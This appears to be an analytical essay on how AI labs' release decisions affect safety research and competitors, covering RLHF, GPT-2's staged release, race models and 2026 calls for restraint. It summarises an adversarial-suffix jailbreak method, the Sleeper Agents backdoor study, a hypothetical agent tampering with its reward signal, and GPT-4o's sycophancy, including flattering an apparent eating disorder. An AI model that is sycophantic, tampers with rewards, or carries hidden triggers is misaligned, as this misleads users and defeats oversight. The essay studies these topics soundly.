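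Most of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees doubted the scientific value of experiments on models they could reach only through an API. One, who worked in industry, defended such experiments by comparing the models to the Large Hadron Collider, which few organisations could build but many physicists use. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the collider is a public project whose users know how it works, while the companies that own language models choose what to reveal about them.

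Open weights remove these limits, but some of the most useful safety work has needed hosted products as well. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for strings of characters that would make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The researchers ran the search on open models because it requires gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output. They then tried the strings on hosted products and found that the attack mattered commercially, since it often worked on GPT-3.5, though rarely on Claude 2.

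Safety tools depend on the form of release in the same way. Inspect, which the UK's AI Safety Institute published in May 2024, is free software for testing both hosted and open models. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released that July, is useful only with open weights. It is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into "features", or patterns that a person can often name. The collection covers over 30 million features of Google's open Gemma 2 models. Training it took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, far more than most university groups have. Gururaja's interviewees had this kind of tool in mind when they spoke of software as funding.

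Those figures measure what Google supplied, not how many people used it. Uptake is better documented for BERT, whose weights Google released in 2018. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, cited the BERT paper. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year. Some of the citing papers only mentioned BERT. It was not a safety tool, but many early studies of bias and of models' inner workings used it. Free weights and convenient software were enough to concentrate a research field on one model, even though most of the public had never heard of it.

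### How learning from human feedback became standard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as a safety project, moved into products, and then returned to researchers. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, had been thinking about how people could train an AI system to do things they can recognise but cannot easily define. That year he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which clip was closer to the intended behaviour. With about 900 of these judgments, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is very hard to specify with a handwritten scoring rule.

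Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which defends that research, recounts how RLHF came to be used in products. A 2017 attempt to apply it to language models did not look promising enough to scale up. A team under Geoffrey Irving completed its first project on language models in 2019, and a later project made the method look ready for products. Another group at OpenAI then developed it into InstructGPT, which preceded ChatGPT by most of a year. By 2023, RLHF was central to how OpenAI trained GPT-4 and Anthropic trained Claude.

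For a chatbot, the process usually follows the pattern of InstructGPT, with people comparing answers and a second model learning to predict their choices. This second model, the reward model, gives each answer a score, *r*. The standard formula turns the scores of answers A and B into a probability that a person would prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises this to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

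The reward model then takes the place of the human judges, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, so the quantity it learns to maximise is

r(answer) − β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, learned from a limited set of answers. A language model that is free to chase the score can find strange text that the reward model rates highly and people would dislike. Even with a good reward model, the method trains for approval, which is not always the same as truth or the user's interest.

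### Did a safety technique speed up the industry?

Some people who worry about AI risk think RLHF helped sales more than safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued this there in a comment on Christiano's defence of RLHF. He thought ChatGPT had done as much to advance the development of more powerful AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference from GPT-3.

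Christiano disagreed on almost every step. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have done nearly as well, and that ChatGPT became popular because it was a convenient chatbot that anyone could try, at a time when people had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought that other developers would have adopted RLHF eventually, and that delaying it would have left the public underestimating the technology for longer, followed by a more abrupt shock. In his view, the research also had a large benefit, because researchers could not make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, until they had built the simple solution and seen how it failed.

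Habryka and Christiano disagreed partly over how to measure AI investment. Once Habryka explained that he put the 2023 total at between $200 billion and $500 billion, Christiano accepted $10 billion as ChatGPT's share, an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks, and thought his own work at OpenAI might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Habryka replied that money drawn in by ChatGPT was probably three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards more general systems. Both men said their numbers were guesses.

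The evidence they had was thin. OpenAI offered two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and only the later one used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later model was modestly better. One commenter had found the earlier model unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better. But the earlier model had also learned from answers that people had rated highly, and the later one may have had different underlying data. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users in February 2023, as a sign of what a product without RLHF would be like. This relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. A fair comparison would have offered the public models trained with each method on the same free website, which never happened.

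Christiano's argument about the launch seems stronger, because InstructGPT had used the same technique and caused little excitement. Habryka may still be right that RLHF made the chatbot fit to sell, in which case the technique and the release depended on each other. Either way, millions of people were soon using a system trained with RLHF, and many more people could investigate its weaknesses.

### An update that flattered its users

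The clearest of those weaknesses is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people when it should not. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which the chatbot wrote.

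OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of why an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people sometimes use to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

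The tests before launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback and launched the update. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the company was researching related matters such as emotional reliance.

Researchers had described sycophancy well before this. In December 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated opinions. In October 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues, came very close to the later explanation. They found sycophancy in five leading chatbots and examined the human judgments used to train reward models. Answers that matched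 the user's views were more likely to be preferred, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. More broadly, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a 2023 paper, noted that researchers had been demonstrating such faults for years.

So the release gave higher priority to a failure that researchers already knew about. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a fault at that scale was much harder to treat as only a research topic. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a launch. It also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and said that this use would become a larger part of its safety work.

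Academic research on sycophancy also turned to how chatbots respond to personal problems. Many earlier tests measured whether a chatbot would give up a correct answer or echo a political view. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., October 2025) tested 11 models on personal dilemmas and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to make amends, but rated its answers more highly. The GPT-4o episode made such work easier to justify, but research on sycophancy was already growing, so it is unclear how much of the work would have happened anyway.

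### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had worked on AI risk since long before large language models, mostly through mathematics and philosophy. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

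Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons for keeping research private. Insights into how to direct powerful AI might also help people build it, and it was hard to tell in advance which ones would. Researchers who worried about this held back from promising ideas, and they reported thinking more freely in meetings that everyone knew would stay private. Writing for outsiders also took time. Soares thought outsiders would lose little, since machine-learning researchers were not using MIRI's published theories anyway. MIRI had published its ideas for years without a usable system, and people who trained models had found little in them that they could run.

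MIRI expected its policy of not disclosing research by default to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting people, raising money and getting useful criticism would be harder, and researchers elsewhere could not build on its work. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post about the policy's announcement, Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for outreach and for building the field, but sensible for pure research.

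Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main private project had "largely failed". It had tried to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and direct than today's machine learning. He could not tell whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. Despite the secrecy, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, and it did not hold its usual winter fundraiser.

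The research's failure can't fairly be blamed on secrecy, since most ambitious theoretical projects fail and MIRI's public work was hardly transforming the field. But secrecy limited what others could learn from the failure. Outsiders knew the project's aim but not what MIRI had tried, so another group could spend years on the same dead end. MIRI's influence seems to come from what it published. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee thought that many ideas from its earlier theoretical work had become foundational in discussions of agency, which is an insider's view but a plausible one. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the organisation had turned to policy and public outreach, which it had set aside in 2018.

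### Risks that current products do not show

MIRI did not try to make current systems more robust because it thought a far more capable AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. More generally, researchers who follow products may neglect a problem until a product has it. Christiano partly conceded this in his defence of RLHF, since he thought it was hard to interest most people in a speculative failure that nobody had observed. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed had a related worry that the field gathers around one promising method and abandons the rest.

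A commenter on Christiano's post gave an example of what such research could miss. Suppose Alice trains an AI agent and it learns to tamper with the program that calculates its reward. She penalizes the agent whenever it comes close to tampering, and it stops. Bob objects that a more capable agent would learn how to do many things, including tampering, while exploring its surroundings for ordinary reasons. No single action would look like an attempt to tamper, so the penalty would never apply. The penalty's success on Alice's agent would therefore tell her little about whether it would work on the more capable agent she was worried about.

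OpenAI's tests before the sycophancy episode are a counterexample to the idea that companies look only at failures their products have already shown. The company checked whether its most advanced models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, which were largely concerns about future capabilities. It had no launch test for flattery, although users met it every day and researchers had already documented it.

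Researchers can also produce a failure deliberately. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, did not reliably remove the behaviour. No commercial chatbot was known to act this way, and the experiment could not show that the behaviour would arise by accident, because the researchers had planted it. But it gave others a concrete example of a danger that had previously been mainly theoretical.

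## How one company's release decision changes what its rivals do

Rival companies also study each other's releases, but they have their own systems to sell or hold back. They may copy a company that shows restraint, as several developers did after OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. They may also hurry to respond when a company launches a product, as Google did after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022.

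### GPT-2 and the developers who followed it

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, the model wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news article. Machine learning researchers expected each other to share such advances, but OpenAI released only a small version, with 117 million parameters, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger models, the training code and important parts of the dataset because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce abuse and spam.

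According to Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, OpenAI next posted a 345-million-parameter version in May and said it would share two larger versions, of 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with selected partners working on defences against misuse. It finished posting the weights about nine months after the first announcement. Crootof thought that sharing with partners eased one problem with closed research, which is that it favours large institutions over small ones.

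Other developers copied parts of OpenAI's approach to releasing GPT-2 within eight months. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a model in the style of GPT-2, and held back a large version partly because of OpenAI's argument. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, limited its release of a social chatbot, described how people could misuse it and suggested ways to spot other people's misleading chatbots. Connor Leahy, who later criticised the publication of the GPT-3 paper, reproduced the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on his own and planned to post it, but decided against it to help establish responsible release habits.

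The start-up AI21 Labs released a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and justified the size by noting that the public versions of GROVER and GPT-2 were just as large. This was a weaker kind of restraint than Leahy's, because AI21 was only matching what others had already made public. The same reasoning would have allowed a larger release as soon as OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2.

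These cases are good evidence that one company's decision can change what others do, since Leahy and the developers of GROVER both gave OpenAI's example as a reason. But there are only a few cases, and all of them involve text generators from the same year. Crootof wrote before OpenAI released the full model, and thanked Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had both worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, for conversations that informed the article. An account written later or by someone less close to the company might have been less favorable.

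At the time, many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Some accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) report in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

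Whittlestone and Ovadya trace disagreements about releasing AI research to three kinds of belief. People disagree about which risk is worse, since open research may help criminals while closed research may concentrate power in a few rich laboratories. They also disagree about whether withholding research works. Another group may soon build the same thing, but even a short delay can give defenders time to prepare. Finally, they disagree about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive, and someone who expects them soon might want researchers to practise restraint on a fairly harmless model.

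The GPT-2 case supported both sides of the second disagreement. Leahy's copy showed that one determined person could undo OpenAI's precaution, but he decided not to post it, which showed that the precaution could persuade someone able to ignore it. Still, a practice is fragile if it depends on persuading every such person.

With its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI stopped releasing weights in stages and sold access through an API instead. This brought in money and gave the company more control than it could have over GPT-2's files. The practice of keeping the most powerful models closed outlasted staged release. Rivals had commercial reasons to copy it, because a company that keeps its weights private still has a product to sell. Habibi's finding about which models stay closed is consistent with either caution or profit as the motive.

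A company can overstate a danger to justify secrecy that suits it, which Crootof called the pretext problem. She proposed that companies explain what a withheld system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge their reasons. Google had already said in 2019 that it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it, weighing the scale of benefits and harms, how unusual the work was and what could reduce the risk. Publishing these factors helps, but outsiders cannot check a particular decision against them unless the company also publishes its reasoning.

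### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic's chief executive believes a company can deliberately make its rivals more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". In his account, other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety techniques once it publishes them. Responsible practices also attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices to compete for staff. Finally, Anthropic's published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

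Amodei gives the most detail about hiring. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

A company could influence its rivals by publishing techniques and policies while keeping its models private. But Amodei thinks this works better for the leading company, and he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. In practice, staying in the lead has meant building and selling frontier models.

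His essay does not identify the practices or companies in the hiring story, so outsiders cannot check it. The spread of RLHF from OpenAI and DeepMind to Anthropic is better documented, but RLHF also made chatbots more useful, so even a company that did not care about safety would have had a reason to adopt it.

Safety frameworks, the company rules for what safeguards more capable models need, are closer to what Amodei has in mind. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), mentions both and wants them to become widely mandated safety bars, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. The two competitors therefore have comparable public commitments, and one is willing to cite the other's as a model. The resemblance alone does not show that either company copied the other,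 or that the rules changed what either would have done.

The order of events is clearer for embedded evaluators, outside testers with access similar to an employee's. Amodei called for them in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to them without waiting for anyone else. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several leading AI companies signed later that month, advocated similar steps. According to Global News, Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The practice seems to have spread from one company to an industry agreement, though worry about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems that summer would have pushed everyone in the same direction.

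*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), objects that when Anthropic builds ever more powerful models in order to lead on safety, it encourages rivals to copy both the models and the safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because even the leading safety practices are still badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the approach has some effect even when a company is not in front, so it cannot fully justify the effort to stay ahead.

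Mowshowitz likes the hiring story but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice they think it values, and the companies they turn down would then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. His larger objection is harder to answer because it depends on how much Anthropic's presence speeds up its competitors, which neither he nor Amodei estimates.

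### Two "code reds"

Before ChatGPT, Google kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public, and Anthropic held back Claude in 2022. Their restraint did not stop OpenAI from launching ChatGPT that November. Google declared a "code red" in response, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147* three years later. Google released Bard and Microsoft released its Bing chatbot within six months of ChatGPT's launch, and Anthropic released Claude in 2023.

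Google's alarm is stronger evidence of influence than a general rise in AI products would be, because Google was reacting to a competitor's launch of a specific product, ChatGPT. The InstructGPT paper had not caused similar alarm, and Google's own researchers already knew how to build a chatbot. Google learned something about demand from ChatGPT's launch that it could not have learned from a paper or from a model in its own laboratory. Without ChatGPT, Google might still have released LaMDA or another chatbot later.

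The positions were reversed in December 2025, when Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. Google's image generator Nano Banana had become very popular in August, and in November its Gemini 3 model had passed OpenAI's on LM Arena, a public ranking of models. Anthropic had moved slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate customers. According to the Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, Altman told staff to pause side projects, including the video generator Sora, for eight weeks and focus on ChatGPT.

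In his memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" in improving the chatbot. These signals include the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic that spring. Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the higher engagement. A rival's success therefore brought forward a launch date and also affected which training signals OpenAI chose to emphasise.

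The article relies partly on unnamed people. The increase in use, which one person who worked on the model described as a "wow" bump, might have led OpenAI to return to user feedback even without pressure from Google. Competition also did not end every delay, since Google held a more powerful mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, for safety evaluations before releasing it at about the same time to its highest-paying subscribers.

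### A race between two teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this kind of pressure with a mathematical model of a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how many safety precautions to take. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Knowing a rival's capability can increase the danger.

A simplified version with two teams and invented numbers shows how. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, also between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of *c* − *s* wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, using the winner's *s*. A team gets 1 point if it wins and avoids disaster, and nothing otherwise, so its expected score is

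*s* × (its chance of winning)

Suppose first that neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. If both choose the same safety level, *s*, each wins half the time. A team that adds a small amount of safety, *d*, gains *d* in the half of races that it wins, which raises its expected payoff by *d*/2. But the added safety also turns narrow wins into losses in a fraction *d* of all races, which lowers its expected payoff by about *s* × *d*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is 0.5, so both teams choose that level and the chance of disaster is 50%.

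When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, each does best by setting its safety at half its capability if the other does the same. Against a rival that follows this rule, a team with capability *c* and safety *s* wins with probability 2(*c* − *s*). Its expected score is 2*s*(*c* − *s*), which is highest when *s* = *c*/2. A team with a capability of 0.7 therefore chooses a safety of 0.35, which leaves a 65% chance of disaster if it wins.

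Finally, suppose both teams know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.1, the size of its lead, without risking defeat. If it chose 0.2, the other team could choose just under 0.1 and win. The leader therefore stays at 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a much larger lead, 0.9 against 0.2, it could choose 0.7 and reduce the chance to 30%.

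| What the teams know | Disaster in a close race (0.7 against 0.6) | Disaster in an uneven race (0.9 against 0.2) | Average over all races |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Their own only | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| Both | 90% | 30% | 67% |

In this version, learning a rival's capability makes a close race much more dangerous and an uneven one safer, and the two effects cancel out on average. The close race is more relevant to American companies, which Amodei wrote are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

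The danger also depends on how much each team minds losing. If a team gets 0.5 points when its rival wins without disaster, the leader in the close race can raise its safety to 0.2 before the other team would gain by undercutting it. If the team gets 0.9 points, the leader can choose complete safety. Companies that trust each other with powerful AI have much less reason to cut corners, even when they are level.

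### What a company can be open about

Companies described as "open" can share different things. Crootof quotes a list by Bostrom that distinguishes openness about science, source code and data from openness about safety techniques and from openness about a project's capabilities, plans and governance. These kinds of openness have very different effects in the two-team race.

If the teams share a safety technique that adds 0.2 to the safety of both without slowing either down, the chance of disaster in the close race with known capabilities falls from 90% to 70%. If the leader in the uneven race instead shares code that raises its rival's capability from 0.2 to 0.8, its lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 30% to 90%. If it shares only its test scores, neither team's capability changes, but the rival learns how much safety it would have to give up to win.

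When a company releases a product, competitors can measure what the system does and may be able to train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. A developer can limit this by choosing what the product displays. When OpenAI launched its reasoning model o1-preview, it hid the written reasoning the model produced before each answer. Pachocki says OpenAI did this mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look good, which would have made it less useful for spotting bad behaviour, and secondarily to prevent distillation.

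The two-team race model leaves out most of the AI industry's complications. It has one finish and one winner, while companies have competed over a series of AI models and learned from each. Its teams earn nothing during the race, so it cannot represent a company that releases a product to fund its next AI model or loses customers after a scandal. It also omits regulators and the possibility that employees might leave a careless company, which is the pressure Amodei relies on.

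It also treats safety as something that only slows a team down. Pachocki disputes that, writing that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment, such as RLHF and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning, has been closely tied to general progress in AI. If so, a company that slows down may also learn less about safety, although he does not conclude that companies should go as fast as they can.

Pachocki describes the incentive in the model almost exactly. OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, because he thinks a company cannot stay at the frontier without it. But he says greatly accelerating this research, especially in the short term, may not be the right thing for the research community to do collectively. In September 2026 he said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become widespread until companies had common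 safety standards.

### Calls for restraint in November 2026

Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November. He asked developers to agree on "common limits" that none would cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour, for example by finding a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Altman backed the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. No other company had agreed to the proposal.

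The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, and the text has *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (sum of log *p* over all the tokens)

A lower figure means better prediction. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) says OpenAI reported about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37% and 40%, respectively. Pachocki expects important new capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be. That range is his forecast, not the limit he wants companies to adopt.

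A shared limit needs a measure that works across companies, and log-perplexity is hard to compare between them. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other divides it into 1,300, its log-perplexity is 0.69, which would put it inside Pachocki's range even though it is no more capable. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion. But OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its internal code, so rivals could not run the same test unless OpenAI shared the sample.

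Perplexity also misses what happens after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason before answering. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, and a limit would have to rely heavily on those.

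Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. In a close race, such disclosure could increase the pressure to cut corners, unless it leads to an agreement that removes the advantage of doing so. If rivals do compete to be responsible, Anthropic does not always set the example. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had.

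Anthropic took its own step on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay on pacing AI. Global News reported that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one. Other reports describe a narrower pause. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the company put off the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also refers to "some" launches. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to its most advanced ones.

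The company also moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Smaller research projects would continue. It was moving well over 100 technical employees to work on security, alignment and monitoring. It said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and it adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

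This restraint costs more than holding back GPT-2 did. In 2019 OpenAI had no commercial product and so no sales to lose, while Amodei wrote of "costly delays" less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose about 10% on the day the essay appeared, so investors did not obviously punish the company. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the price had been volatile since the flotation, but the rise counts somewhat against the view that shareholders always force companies to launch.

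OpenAI had made a similar choice in September, when it dropped plans to release the successor to GPT-6 Astra after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Exame cites. The two companies therefore held back models within about two months of each other, but for different reasons, since Anthropic was waiting for better defences against misuse. The decisions could be a sign of restraint spreading, although neither company's explanation mentions the other's example.

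Google kept releasing models during the same period. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model on 18 November that Google described as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, and Google made it available to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. Google recommends a more powerful model, Carbon, for the hardest projects.

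Google's launch of Neon shows how much competition a company faces when it holds a model back. It does not show how Google would respond to Anthropic's pause, because Neon launched 12 days before Amodei's essay. Google was more cautious with the version built for cybersecurity, which it planned to offer only to trusted defenders.

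## How rapid adoption makes a released system hard to change

Withdrawing a released model is harder than holding back a new one, because people have already built it into their work and sometimes their private lives. Software firms write programs around how a model behaves, and individuals learn which requests get good answers from it. Customers come to expect its design choices, such as how warm its tone is or how it connects to other software. When those choices change, some people lose time or money, and they often share an online forum where they can organise against the change.

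In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma suggests that wide adoption of an AI system reveals harms that might justify a safety decision but also makes that decision harder to carry out.

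### ChatGPT's billion users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a year after its launch. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the figures OpenAI announced later: 200 million in August 2024, 500 million at the end of March 2025, 800 million that October and more than 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, or roughly one person in seven worldwide. By December 2026 OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users, including personal subscriptions and business accounts.

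These are OpenAI's own figures, and news reports sometimes mix different measures. At the end of July 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the company's claim of more than a billion active users for OpenAI as a whole. According to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, that total included people who used OpenAI's models through other companies' services, and ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users shortly afterwards.

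OpenAI had expected to reach a billion weekly active users about seven months earlier. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, links the slower growth to stronger competition and to users' anger over GPT-5, which replaced a popular model in August 2025. If that is right, an unpopular change of model can slow a company's growth.

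ChatGPT's large user base probably gives OpenAI some bargaining power with governments. OpenAI claimed more than two million corporate customers in July 2026, according to Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users*. A government that blocked ChatGPT would now interrupt the work of many of its citizens and companies, so officials might prefer to negotiate changes to the product. But a fault in ChatGPT also affects more people than a fault in a little-used chatbot, which gives officials a stronger reason to intervene. User numbers alone aren't enough to determine which effect is larger. That would require evidence that a government had softened or dropped a rule because so many people used the product.

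Wide adoption seems to have helped teenagers' safety. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a survey in which 72% of US teenagers had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly, and argues that a chatbot's personality had become a public health concern. On 29 September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit ChatGPT's replies about body image, sexuality, dieting and risky activities. It also announced new procedures for conversations about self-harm. Wide use had made the problem hard to ignore, and OpenAI could add the controls without taking anything away from adults.

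### A standard for connecting AI to other software

In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules, with free software, for connecting AI applications to tools such as email accounts and databases. A program called an MCP server describes what a tool can do. The AI application passes this description to the model, the model chooses a tool, and the application carries out the request. With a shared standard, developers connecting five applications to 20 tools, for example, would need to adapt only the 25 applications and tools instead of building a separate connection for each of the 100 pairs.

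Anthropic's rivals adopted MCP within a year, and by December 2025 ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the official development kits. Those totals probably overstate serious use. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a study of six online marketplaces for MCP servers, in which more than half of the listed projects were invalid or of little value. Competitors' support is stronger evidence of adoption, since they had reasons to prefer their own standards. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the protocol's quick growth partly to its being open from the start.

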